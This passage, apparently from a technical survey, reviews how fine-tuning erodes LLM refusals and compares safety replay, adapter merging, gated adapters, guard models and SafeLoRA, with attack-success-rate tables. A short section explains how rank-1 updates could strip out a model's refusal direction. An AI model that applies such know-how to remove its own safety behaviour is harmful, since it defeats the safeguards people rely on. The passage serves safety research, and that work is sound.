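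Because the training and test behaviours were different, the reductions cannot come from memorising the test requests. But the study used one training run per model and no replay, and it measured tool calls rather than whether models kept their old refusals. Both halves of the split also came from HarmBench, so they may have similar wording and similar harmful tasks.

A replay study could adapt the design by dividing the behaviours into three groups:

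- one for the replay set
- one for choosing the replay fraction and other settings
- one for the final test

Every paraphrase, translation and jailbreak version of a behaviour should stay in the same group. Splitting individual prompts at random could put a direct request in the replay set and its jailbreak version in the test set. An embedding search between the groups is still worthwhile, because two behaviours listed separately can describe almost the same task.

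### Holding out a source or a whole category

Removing matching prompts tests whether the model refuses new requests similar to those it has practised. A developer may also want to know whether refusals survive when the wording or the kind of harm changes. This requires holding out more than the matching prompts:

| Left out of the replay set | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Copies and paraphrases of test prompts | Refusal of new requests of a familiar kind |
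| Every prompt from the test's source | Refusal despite a different style and method of collection |
| Every prompt from one category of harm | Protection of refusals that the model has not practised |

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed WildJailbreak and tested on HarmBench, so their replay and evaluation prompts came from different sources. Separate sources still need an audit for overlap, because dataset builders often borrow from one another. Oblakov and colleagues used Aegis 2.0, which another organisation had written, as an outside English test, yet 21.3% of its prompts overlapped with their training data.

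Holding out a category answers a question that decontamination cannot: does replaying some refusals protect others? Suppose a developer removes all malware prompts from the replay set and replaces them with the same number of prompts from other categories. After fine-tuning, the ASR on malware requests might be:

- 30% without replay
- 12% with replay but no malware prompts
- 6% with replay that includes malware prompts

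Replay lowers the rate by 24 points, and 18 of those points come without any malware examples in the replay set. If the middle figure were 29% instead, nearly all of the benefit would depend on including them. Repeating the test with several categories would show whether the result is typical.

If malware is the held-out category, the developer must decide what counts as malware, because categories overlap. A request for a phishing email with an infected attachment is both fraud and malware, so it should be left out too. Once the experiment is over, the category should go back into the replay set, because a deployed model benefits from practice on every kind of request it should refuse.

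In situation (b), the new policy's examples also need an audit, because they are safety data and may contain prompts from the old policy's tests. If the new policy concerns drug dosages, splitting its data by drug would be more informative than splitting it by prompt. The model would train on questions about some drugs and be tested on questions about others, including general questions that it should still answer. With a split by prompt, it could do well by memorizing which drug names call for a refusal.

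## Whether one adapter can hold two refusal policies

If the dosage policy passes that test on new drugs, the developer still has to check that the model keeps its older policy on weapons, fraud and self-harm. The developer would probably like a single LoRA adapter to hold both policies, because one adapter is simpler to store and update than two, and there is no need to choose between adapters for each request. This is situation (b), in which the model learns a safety policy from the new data.

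### Four requirements

The test needs two reference models. The earlier-policy model is the model before it learned about dosages, and the new-policy model is a copy trained on the dosage examples without replay. A consolidated adapter passes if it meets four requirements, each within a margin that the developer sets in advance:

- On prompts that the old policy forbids, it refuses as often as the earlier-policy model.
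- On prompts that the new policy forbids, it refuses as often as the new-policy model.
- On benign prompts that both policies allow, it refuses no more often than the earlier-policy model.
- Where the policies conflict, it follows a written rule about which takes precedence.

In the table, the precedence rule is to refuse whenever either policy requires a refusal.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Earlier-policy model | New-policy model | Required result |
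|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | "Write an email that tricks people into sending me their bank password" | Refuses | May answer | Refusal |
| New policy | "I weigh 60 kg. How much ibuprofen should I take tonight?" | Answers | Refuses | Refusal |
| Borderline benign | "How does ibuprofen reduce pain?" | Answers | May refuse | Answer |
| Conflict | "How much paracetamol would kill an adult?" | Refuses, because of the self-harm rule | Answers, as a general question about a medicine | Refusal |

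The policies don't conflict in the second row, because the old one has no rule about dosages. In the fourth row, the old policy forbids something the new one allows.

A model that refuses everything would pass three of the four rows, so the developer should report each row separately. Averaging the refusal rows can also hide a large loss on one policy. Suppose the test has 400 old-policy prompts and 100 new-policy prompts, and the reference models refuse 95% and 92% of them, respectively. If the consolidated adapter refuses 94% and 60%, the overall refusal rate falls only from 94.4% to 87.2%, even though about a third of the new-policy refusals are lost.

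The precedence rule has to be in the training data as well as the test. If the two datasets give opposite answers to the same prompt, the model learns a compromise that nobody chose. Let q be the share of those examples that refuse, and p the model's probability of refusing. The loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and it is smallest when p = q. With 300 examples that refuse and 100 that answer, the model would therefore refuse 75% of the time. If it always picks its most likely response, it would always refuse, simply because one dataset was larger. To avoid this, the developer should find the conflicting prompts before training and rewrite their answers to follow the rule.

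A search found no experiment that trained two written refusal policies into one adapter and tested both. The evidence is indirect and mostly concerns one ordinary task plus one safety behaviour.

### Two kinds of refusal in one model

In the closest study, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to refuse both harmful requests and questions they cannot know the answer to, such as questions about invented people.

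When safety training came before knowledge training, the models refused harmful requests well but lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly, which refusal rates alone would not have shown. The reverse order produced both kinds of refusal without that damage.

Son and colleagues then looked for each kind of refusal in the models' activations. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts, with one prompt to refuse and one answerable version of it for each kind of refusal. They used these prompts to compute a refusal direction for each kind, much as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did. The cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the original and the trained models, at the layer where the directions were most alike.

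The overlap was uneven. A simple classifier trained to separate harmful requests from their harmless versions also sorted 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts sorted only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

Two safety policies would probably share even more of this machinery, since the reasons for refusing are similar under both. This overlap could help an adapter hold both policies, because it can reuse what it learned from the first when it is trained on the second, but it could also make the effects of the dosage training spread to questions that the old policy allows. We can't tell from the 213 sets which is more likely, because Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which every model already behaved as intended.

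### Joint training on both datasets

The most direct approach is to train a new adapter on both datasets at once. This avoids sequential training, but it requires data for the old policy or a safety replay set as a substitute.

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, compare joint training with merging two separately trained adapters. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the best weights for each dataset alone, H₁ and H₂ the curvature of each loss, and w the share of the first dataset in the mixture. If each loss is roughly quadratic, then

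θ_joint = (wH₁ + (1 − w)H₂)⁻¹ (wH₁θ₁ + (1 − w)H₂θ₂)

θ_merged = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Joint training and merging give the same result if H₁ = H₂ and λ = w. Otherwise, joint training can move the weights by a different fraction along each direction in weight space, while merging moves every weight by the same fraction.

For example, suppose a certain weight should be 0 for the old policy and 1 for the new one. The old policy's loss has a curvature of 9 in this weight and the new policy's has a curvature of 1. With equal amounts of data, joint training sets the weight to

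(9 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.1

while an equal merge sets it to 0.5. The old policy's loss rises by ½ × 9 × 0.1² = 0.045 in the first case and ½ × 9 × 0.5² = 1.125 in the second. If another weight matters mostly to the new policy, joint training can move that one almost all the way to 1.

Zangooei and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-8B to judge whether a response meets a criterion, such as leaking unsafe content. In one dataset the task was to judge single responses, and in the other it was to pick which of two responses met the criterion. On single responses, joint training achieved an average macro-F1 of 90.4 out of 100 over six criteria. Merging scored 86.6 even with the best λ for each criterion, below the 87.9 from training on single responses alone.

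An earlier project on judge models, Prometheus 2, found the opposite. Zangooei and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Prometheus 2 used two separately collected datasets, so the two models made different errors and averaging cancelled some of them. The newer study built its second dataset from the first by rewriting each response until the correct verdict changed.

Two refusal policies written at different times look more like the Prometheus 2 case. But a developer could write the dosage data as close pairs, each with a personalised question and a general question about the same drug, and the data would then be more like the newer study's. Neither result establishes whether one adapter can hold two refusal policies. The newer study also tested only one of its two formats, whereas a consolidated adapter has to do well on both policies.

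### Continued training of one adapter

The second route is to continue training the old policy's adapter on the new policy while replaying some old examples. Most experiments that chain safety training stages don't test exactly this. For example, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado merged each adapter into the model before training the next.

Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2026), in *Forget About It*, did keep a single adapter throughout. They trained it on four classification tasks in turn: types of entity in DBpedia, sentiment in Amazon reviews, topics of Yahoo questions and topics of news articles. Their question was whether replay is necessary at all. As an alternative they tested sequential fine-tuning with averaging (SFA), which periodically moves the weights θ part of the way back towards their values a at the start of the task:

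θ ← βa + (1 − β)θ

Training then continues from the averaged weights. In the adapter experiments, the weights were averaged four times per task. Other methods tested included Lookahead, an older method in which the reference point moves along with the averages, and AIMMerging, which combines replay with merging at moments chosen by monitoring training.

| Method on Qwen3-14B | Average final accuracy on the four tasks (%) |
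|---|---|
| SFA | 79.9 |
| Lookahead | 79.6 |
| AIMMerging | 78.9 |
| Replay | 78.6 |

SFA beat replay in all three runs, by 1.3 points on average, and took 18.5% less training time in the stage the researchers timed. The ranking was different on smaller models, where SFA scored below AIMMerging by 2.7 points at 1.7 billion parameters and by 0.4 points at 8 billion.

Combining averaging with replay can also work better than either alone. When Kleiman and colleagues updated all the weights of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, SFA reached 78.4%, replay 78.8% and the combination 79.8%. Each used the same total number of training tokens.

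The averaging weight controls a trade-off between retaining earlier training and learning from later training, which a developer with two policies would also face. In a separate experiment, the same small model learned mathematics and then law. Raising the overall weight on the earlier model from 0.25 to 0.75 increased mathematics accuracy from 69.9% to 73.0% but lowered law accuracy from 91.2% to 88.1%.

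So one adapter can learn several tasks in turn and still do reasonably well on all of them. But the experiments measured classification accuracy, not refusals. The four tasks are also easy to tell apart, and the adapter never has to respond to the same news article differently in different tasks. Two refusal policies, however, require different responses to prompts that may differ by only a few words.

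### The algebra of merging two adapters

The third option is to train a separate adapter for each policy and then combine them. This doesn't require the old training data if the old adapter is available, but it is easy to get wrong.

Leaving out the constant scaling factors, the two updates are B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. The usual aim is to add the first update and a fraction λ of the second:

ΔW = B₁A₁ + λB₂A₂

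Each adapter is stored as two separate matrices, so a programmer might add the matrices first and multiply afterwards. That gives something else:

(B₁ + λB₂)(A₁ + λA₂) = B₁A₁ + λ²B₂A₂ + λB₁A₂ + λB₂A₁

The second adapter now has weight λ² instead of λ, which is 0.25 instead of 0.5 when λ = 0.5. The last two terms each combine half of one adapter with half of the other, and neither adapter learned them.

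With single numbers in place of matrices, let B₁ = 2, A₁ = 3, B₂ = 4, A₂ = 1 and λ = 0.5. The correct sum is 6 + 2 = 8, but adding the factors gives 4 × 3.5 = 14. If B₂ = −4 and A₂ = −1, the second adapter is unchanged, since (−4) × (−1) = 4. The correct sum is still 8, but adding the factors gives 0 × 2.5 = 0. The result of adding the factors therefore depends on how the adapter is stored.

Stacking the matrices avoids the problem:

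B = [B₁, λB₂] and A = [A₁; A₂], so BA = B₁A₁ + λB₂A₂

This stores the exact sum as one adapter of rank r₁ + r₂. Two rank-16 adapters become one rank-32 adapter, which is still tiny compared with the model.

### Safety replay against a merged safety adapter

Paramkusham (2026) made this mistake in the first version of *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* and corrected it in the second, which reports both sets of results. The experiment concerns situation (a), testing whether an adapter can combine an ordinary domain with general safety behaviour.

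The models were TinyLlama 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The first refused none of the harmful test requests before training, while Gemma and Llama refused nearly all of them. Each learned healthcare questions, legal texts or financial texts, either in their normal form or with misleading statements added. With three random seeds and four training methods, this came to 216 runs:

- **Ordinary training** produced a rank-16 adapter from up to 15,000 domain examples.
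- **Safety replay** trained a fresh adapter on domain data mixed with up to 5,000 safety examples. This made a replay fraction of 30% for healthcare, but only 7.1% for law and 7.5% for finance.
- **Merging** added half of a separately trained safety adapter to the ordinary one.
- **Safety DPO** continued from the ordinary adapter with 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

All the safety data came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two responses. Replay and the safety adapter used only the preferred responses.

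Paramkusham measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers, and the share of 200 harmful HarmBench requests that the model did not refuse in all the runs. The paper calls this share the attack success rate (ASR), although a response without a refusal phrase isn't necessarily harmful.

Ordinary training raised the ASR of the two aligned models by 3.3 points on average. The largest increase was for Gemma on healthcare, from 1.5% to 11.8%. Gemma's TruthfulQA score fell by 5.6 to 6.9 points after training on healthcare and finance, while Llama's rose by about 2 after law and finance. The misleading statements made no consistent difference. A 100-question test of social bias compared only the original models with the ordinary adapters and was too small for a firm result.

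The next table gives the change relative to ordinary training, in percentage points, averaged over domains and both kinds of data.

| Method | ASR, Gemma and Llama | Largest rise in ASR, Gemma or Llama | TruthfulQA, Gemma and Llama | ASR, TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety replay | +9.6 | +44.7 | −0.5 | −5.3 |
| Merging, full updates added | +1.3 | +5.8 | −1.9 | −4.1 |
| Merging, factors added (first version) | +9.1 | +29.5 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
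| Safety DPO | −0.1 | +1.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Replay made the aligned models less safe, and the size of the effect varied widely between seeds. After training on the normal finance data, Gemma's attack success rate (ASR) was 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% for the three seeds. Correct merging left the ASR almost unchanged but lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by another 3.8 points. Safety DPO had no effect because the model barely learned to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones.

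The likely cause is the safety data, because most of the preferred responses in HH-RLHF are helpful answers, not refusals. Even without any domain training, the safety adapter raised Gemma's ASR from 1.5% to 24.5%. Replaying such data trained Gemma to answer, although a safety replay set is meant to preserve refusals.

The replay runs also used more than four times as much legal and financial data as the ordinary runs. That difference can't explain the worst result, an increase of 44.7 points for Gemma on healthcare, because both methods used the same 9,502 healthcare examples. But replay used smaller batches and a larger mixture, which led to nearly three times as many weight updates, and those extra updates could have caused some of the damage.

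The merging correction is the more useful result for a developer with two adapters. With the same adapters and the same λ, adding the full updates instead of the factors cut the average increase in ASR from 9.1 points to 1.3. The faulty merge gave the safety adapter half its intended weight, which should have helped because that adapter itself harmed Gemma. The extra cross terms are therefore a plausible cause of the larger increase, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect because the faulty merge also left out part of the safety adapter.

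The second version also corrected a scoring error. The original program searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals such as "I can't" when the model used a curly apostrophe. The correction lowered Llama's measured ASR after normal legal training from 70.2% to 10.2%.

Paramkusham did not measure over-refusal, so even the merged adapters with a low attack success rate might fail the third requirement. Repeating the experiment with real refusals, borderline benign prompts, and a second written policy instead of the domain data would come close to the two-policy test.

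### Interference between adapters

Even when two adapters' updates are added correctly, the result may not behave like either adapter. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon merged four public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B in *Audit Before You Merge*. Naive merging lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on school mathematics and 18.3 points on a coding test. Scaling the updates by 0.5 kept both scores close to those of the unmerged model.

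Scaling down is less attractive for refusals. At half strength, the dosage adapter may disturb the old policy less, but the model may also refuse fewer dosage questions. A developer would have to try several values of λ on a development set and check all four requirements each time.

Aharon and colleagues also found that some public adapters had been trained on a different version of the base model or contained almost no update. Including these made interference look about 10 points worse. The version mismatch can also occur between two adapters from the same developer if the base model changed between the two policies.

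There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble when the two policies are similar. In *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, Xu, Min and colleagues (2026) prove that merged adapters still classify every task correctly under certain assumptions, mainly that inputs from different tasks are nearly orthogonal (their vectors barely overlap). An update learned from one task then has almost no effect on inputs from another.

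Questions about fraud and dosages may be far enough apart for this to hold approximately, but general and personalised questions about the same drug are not. Suppose an adapter adds 1.0 to the refusal score of a personalised question, and a general question's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with that question's vector. In a linear model with vectors of equal length, the general question's refusal score would rise by 0.8. The model will then over-refuse general questions unless the training data include such questions with answers.

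### Rank and rounding

If a serving system accepts only adapters of a certain rank, the developer has to compress the merged adapter. The standard method computes the singular value decomposition of the sum and keeps its r strongest directions. *Compress then Merge* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that an adapter with small weights can then lose much more than one with large weights.

Take two rank-2 adapters that act in entirely different directions. The old policy's update has singular values 10 and 9, and the new policy's has 3 and 2. Compressing the sum to rank 2 keeps 10 and 9 and removes the new policy completely. The usual measure of error would hardly reveal this, because the share of the squared size that disappears is only

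(3² + 2²) ÷ (10² + 9² + 3² + 2²) = 13/194 ≈ 6.7%

He and colleagues choose the directions before merging. They first rescale the updates so that a large one can't dominate, then find matrices U and V that represent all of them reasonably well. Each original update becomes a small r × r matrix, and they merge these and convert the result back:

Oₜ = UᵀΔWₜV and ΔW = U · merge(O₁, …, O_T) · Vᵀ

If the rescaling makes both updates in the example equally large, this keeps the strongest direction of each. He and colleagues report better results on vision and language tasks than other methods that produce a single low-rank adapter, though merging without a rank limit still worked better. For only two policies, keeping the full rank r₁ + r₂ is simpler and loses nothing.

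A further loss can occur when the developer adds the adapter to the model's own weights. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.6, for example, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained adapters that make models less easily swayed by hints in a prompt. Merging the adapters into bfloat16 weights changed the test results of 48 of 51 trained models by more than a tolerance the researchers had set beforehand. The developer should therefore run the two-policy test on the model in the exact form users will receive.

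### Gated adapters and the cost of wrong routing

If one adapter cannot meet all four requirements, the developer can keep the old policy in the frozen model and switch on a separate adapter only when the new policy applies. *CLEAR* (2026) tests a related design with one general safety adapter. A small network called a gate reads the model's activations for the prompt and produces a number g between 0 and 1, which scales the adapter:

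h′ = (W + g(x)ΔW)h

Here h is the input to a layer and h′ is its output. At g = 0 the model behaves exactly as it did before, and at g = 1 the adapter has its full effect. g stays fixed for the whole response.

The gate learns from WildJailbreak prompts labelled harmful or benign, with extra weight on harmful prompts that look harmless and harmless ones that look like jailbreaks. The adapter learns only from harmful prompts with safe responses. The results for Llama 3 8B, in percent, were:

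| Training | ASR on HarmBench | Harmful XSTest prompts refused | Benign XSTest prompts refused | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.3 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.1 |
| All weights updated | 2.0 | 94.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 |
| Adapter always on | 0.0 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.7 |
| Gated adapter | 0.5 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 |

The gate preserved most of the model's ability in mathematics and caused less over-refusal than the other two methods. On Gemma-2 2B, however, over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 9.6% with the gated adapter, while it fell to 4.4% with the adapter always on. On an Alpaca model that already had some safety training, the gated adapter lowered the ASR from 22.5% to 0.5% but raised over-refusal from 2.0% to 9.2%.

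The gate's mistakes cause problems in both directions. If g is low for a harmful prompt, the model responds as though it had no safety adapter. Suppose the adapter blocks every harmful answer when it is on, but the gate wrongly leaves it off for 10% of harmful prompts. If those prompts are typical, the original model answers 32.3% of them, and the overall ASR is about 3.2%. The actual rate could be higher, because the harmful prompts that the gate misses may also be the ones the original model is more likely to answer.

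If g is high for a benign prompt, the model may refuse, because it uses an adapter that was never trained to answer anything. How well the gate separates harmful prompts from benign ones also depends on the model's size. For Qwen2.5, the area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.78 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.96 in the 7-billion-parameter one.

A version for the dosage policy would train the gate to recognise personalised dosage questions. The old policy would then be unchanged on every prompt where g is zero, which almost guarantees that the first requirement is met. The hard part would be training the gate to distinguish "How much ibuprofen should I take?" from "How much ibuprofen is in one tablet?" *CLEAR* used a single safety adapter, so it has no results on two competing policies.

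### Adapters generated for a chosen set of policies

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) generates an adapter for whatever set of policies a user needs. A hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, takes the policy texts as input and outputs LoRA matrices. Masking a policy's text switches that policy off, so one system can serve every combination. Training a separate model for each subset of n policies would take 2ⁿ models, or 256 for eight policies.

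To teach the hypernetwork what each policy does, Pathmanathan and Huang had a reasoning model answer harmful prompts when given all the policies, all except the relevant one, only the relevant one, or none. The hypernetwork learned to reproduce each kind of response from the matching mask, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO.

With every policy switched on, one generated adapter has to carry them all. The share of safe responses on the test set was:

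| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model (%) | 7-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8 | 80.0 |
| All policies written in the prompt | 87.5 | 93.6 |
| Model trained on all policies | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1 | 97.6 |

This is some of the best evidence that one adapter can hold several policies when they agree. Each policy covers a category of harm, such as violence or privacy, and they all push the model towards safer responses. Unlike the conflict row of the two-policy test, the experiment doesn't test policies that conflict, and a measure of safe responses can't detect over-refusal.

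Switching policies off was less reliable. Pathmanathan and Huang masked two of three policies at a time, a combination absent from the training data, and counted how often each policy came up in the model's reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, masking the misinformation and privacy policies reduced mentions of them by 77% and 52%, respectively, and barely changed mentions of the sexual-content policy. But masking the privacy and sexual-content policies also changed mentions of the misinformation policy, which should have stayed the same. They rose by 34% in the larger model and fell by 20% in the smaller one.

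Policies can therefore still interfere with each other even in a system designed to keep them separate. Routing errors are also a risk, because if the operator masks a policy that should apply, the adapter no longer adds that policy's protection, and the user may get whatever the original model would have said.

### Keeping the policies outside the weights

Another way to avoid interference is to use a separate guard model, which checks prompts or responses against stored rules. *PolicyMem* (2026) gives each policy its own memory slots and adds slots for new policies. The guard model continued to perform strongly on earlier policies as the researchers added more. At first it was poor at identifying which new policy a text violated, but with 50 examples per policy it reached 93% of the performance of joint training.

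*BabelSafe* (2026) comes closest to testing old and new written rules side by side. Its 7-billion-parameter guard model was trained on one set of rules, then a second. It receives the relevant rules as text with every input. After it learned the second set, its F1 score on the basic test queries was 0.97 for both sets, and it wrongly flagged 6% of harmless queries under the old rules and 5% under the new ones. It was much worse at checking responses, missing about half of the violations under either set.

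Equal scores after the update don't show that nothing was lost, because the model might have scored higher on the old rules before it. The guard model also receives the rules with each input, so it relies less on what it retained from training. A chat model could receive its policies in the prompt too, but this would make its inputs longer. In Pathmanathan and Huang's comparison, putting the policies in the prompt used an average of 2,082 tokens per request, against 577 with a generated adapter.

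## How replay compares with methods that store no old data

Good safety examples are hard to find, and replaying poor ones can leave a model less safe than replaying none. A developer could avoid needing them by using gentler training settings, correcting the weights after training, or limiting what fine-tuning can change inside the model. Whoever trained the original model could also have prepared it for later fine-tuning. Most tests of these methods fine-tune the model either on an ordinary new task, which is situation (a), or on deliberately harmful data.

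### Gentler training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage that replay is meant to prevent. They started from the settings in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment and fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of gradient accumulation steps. When the settings slowed learning, they trained for more epochs so that the model still learned the task.

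They compared the best settings with replay of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, and with A-GEM, which uses stored safety examples only to correct each update. The attack success rate (ASR) below is the share of 520 harmful AdvBench requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase. MT-Bench rates the usefulness of answers from 1 to 10.

| Method | Stored safety data | Dolly: ASR (%) | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: ASR (%) | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
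|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | No | 16.0 | 4.46 | 18.5 | 4.98 |
| Penalty on large weight changes | No | 14.4 | 3.81 | 18.5 | 4.13 |
| Best settings | No | 4.6 | 4.89 | 8.1 | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | No | 2.7 | 4.33 | 3.1 | 5.38 |
| Replay | Yes | 4.8 | 4.30 | 9.8 | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.6 | 3.81 | 2.3 | 4.16 |

On Dolly, better settings did as well as replay, with the model answering 24 harmful requests under better settings and 25 under replay. This result is a serious challenge to replay, although the paper's headline figure of under 5% holds only for Dolly. No run combined replay with the best settings, so the comparison doesn't show whether replay still helps once the settings are good.

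The refusal phrases include "Hello!", so an answer that greets the user and then helps would count as safe. However, the methods rank in the same order on Dolly when GPT-4o rates harm from 1 to 5: ordinary settings score 1.59, replay 1.42, the best settings 1.34 and weight averaging 1.02.

Kim and colleagues attribute the result to refusals being more fragile than the model's usefulness. As they added random noise to the original model's weights, refusals disappeared while usefulness declined only slowly. Large training steps could therefore damage refusals while the model still appears to work well.

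### Averaging the weights

The weight-averaging method keeps an exponential moving average of the weights during training:

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ

Here θ is the newest set of weights, and the average starts from the original model. On Dolly, η = 0.25 gave the 2.7% ASR in the table. Raising η to 0.4 lowered the ASR to 0% but also lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.29.

The formula doesn't explain these results. After t updates, the original weights make up only ηᵗ of the average, which for η = 0.25 is less than 0.1% after five steps. The average would then be almost identical to the newest weights and should behave like them. The code may have used the average differently from the published formula, so a developer should check it before relying on the method.

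Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models on Dolly and tested all three on WildJailbreak. The last row for each model gives its score on WildJailbreak's benign prompts, where higher is better.

| Model | Test | Ordinary settings | Best settings | Weight averaging | A-GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | AdvBench ASR | 16.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| | WildJailbreak ASR | 57.5 | 48.9 | 37.3 | 43.9 |
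| | Benign prompts | 80.5 | 74.8 | 80.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | AdvBench ASR | 63.5 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| | WildJailbreak ASR | 83.1 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 54.5 |
| | Benign prompts | 88.6 | 80.0 | 87.6 | 78.6 |
| Phi-3 3B | AdvBench ASR | 49.0 | 18.3 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| | WildJailbreak ASR | 80.0 | 65.7 | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| | Benign prompts | 82.9 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 76.7 |

The paper gives both 2.7% and 2.5% for weight averaging on Llama. Better settings helped every model, but Qwen and Phi stayed well above 5% on plain harmful requests. Jailbreaks still often worked, whichever method was used. The comparison omits the original models' WildJailbreak rates, so some of those jailbreaks may already have worked before fine-tuning.

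Neither A-GEM, which uses stored data, nor averaging, which doesn't, was better across all three models. On Qwen, jailbreaks succeeded 54.5% of the time with A-GEM and 70.6% with averaging. On Llama, averaging was safer and kept more of the benign score.

### Why other studies find larger losses

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, training on task data alone raised the attack success rate against Llama 3 from 5.8% to 38.3%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a learning rate of 0.0002, ten times the default in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Adapters usually need a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't try a lower rate, which might have prevented some of the increase in successful attacks.

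Training length also differs, because Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on one dataset at a time, while the Llama 3 model learned three tasks in turn. Settings that work well for one task may therefore change the model too much over a whole sequence.

How much safety a model loses depends on the fine-tuning data as well as the training settings. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 on ORCA, another instruction dataset, they found almost no damage, with an ASR of 0.0% after 15,000 examples and 0.2% after 50,000. *Unforgotten Safety*, which shares four researchers with their paper, measured an ASR of 66.0% after mathematics training, though on a model with much lighter safety training.

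### The limits of low rank

Fine-tuning with a small LoRA adapter can reduce forgetting, but it doesn't reliably prevent it. In Kim and colleagues' Dolly experiment, Llama-2's AdvBench ASR was 3.7% with LoRA and 16.0% with full fine-tuning. But Llama 3's rise to 38.3% happened with rank-16 adapters, and Granite Guardian became incoherent after fine-tuning with a rank-8 adapter in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

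The algebra shows why low rank cannot guarantee protection. To remove the refusal direction r̂ that Arditi and colleagues found, someone could change each weight matrix W whose output feeds into the activations to

W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀW

The change is the product of a column, −r̂, and a row, r̂ᵀW, so its rank is 1. Rank-1 adapters on all such matrices could therefore remove the refusal direction completely. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning specifically favors that update, but a rank limit doesn't rule it out. The limit restricts how many directions an update can use, but safety also depends on which directions it uses and how far it moves along them.

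### Projecting the update with SafeLoRA

SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to control the direction. It needs two versions of the model: the aligned version that users chat with and the version from before instruction and safety training. For each weight matrix, it computes the difference

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

and uses it to build another matrix:

P = VVᵀ ÷ ‖V‖

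where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. After fine-tuning, SafeLoRA compares each adapter update ΔW with PΔW. If their cosine similarity is at or below a threshold τ, it replaces ΔW with PΔW. Otherwise it leaves the update alone.

Suppose V has one column, (0.5, 0), and the update is (3, 4). Then PΔW is (1.5, 0), and its cosine similarity to the update is 0.6. The update stays unchanged if τ = 0.5 and becomes (1.5, 0) if τ = 0.7. The second component disappears because it lies outside the alignment direction. The first shrinks from 3 to 1.5 because P divides by ‖V‖, whereas a strict projection would divide by ‖V‖² and leave it at 3.

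The method assumes that V represents safety, but V also contains everything else the model learned between the two versions, such as how to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

### SafeLoRA and replay on the same models

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied SafeLoRA to the adapters from their task-only runs, which lets us compare it with replay on the same models, tasks and tests. With τ = 0.5, Llama's average ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, while over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%.

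The original Llama refused 72.4% of those benign prompts, so SafeLoRA restored part of its original behaviour, including part of its over-refusal. DER came close to the original on both measures, with an attack success rate of 4.9% and over-refusal of 74.9%, so it preserved the original model's behaviour much better in this comparison. A developer who disliked the original over-refusal might prefer something in between, but SafeLoRA's attack success rate was still more than three times the original model's.

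On Mistral, SafeLoRA didn't help. The ASR was 72.4% with it and 69.6% without it. In a separate run with one task order, raising τ did make a difference, but only at the extreme:

| Threshold τ | Mistral's ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.5 |
| 0.3 | 72.9 |
| 0.5 | 77.5 |
| 1.0 | 50.4 |

A cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so τ = 1.0 replaces every update. The resulting ASR is close to the original model's 52.1%, perhaps because little of the fine-tuning was left. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure task scores after projection, so we can't tell whether the model could still do its new tasks.

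The comparison may also be a little unfair to SafeLoRA. The researchers projected the adapters only after all training had finished, so the second and third adapters had learned to work with unprojected versions of the earlier ones. They also didn't tune the threshold for each model.

### Shrinking the update with CSULoRA

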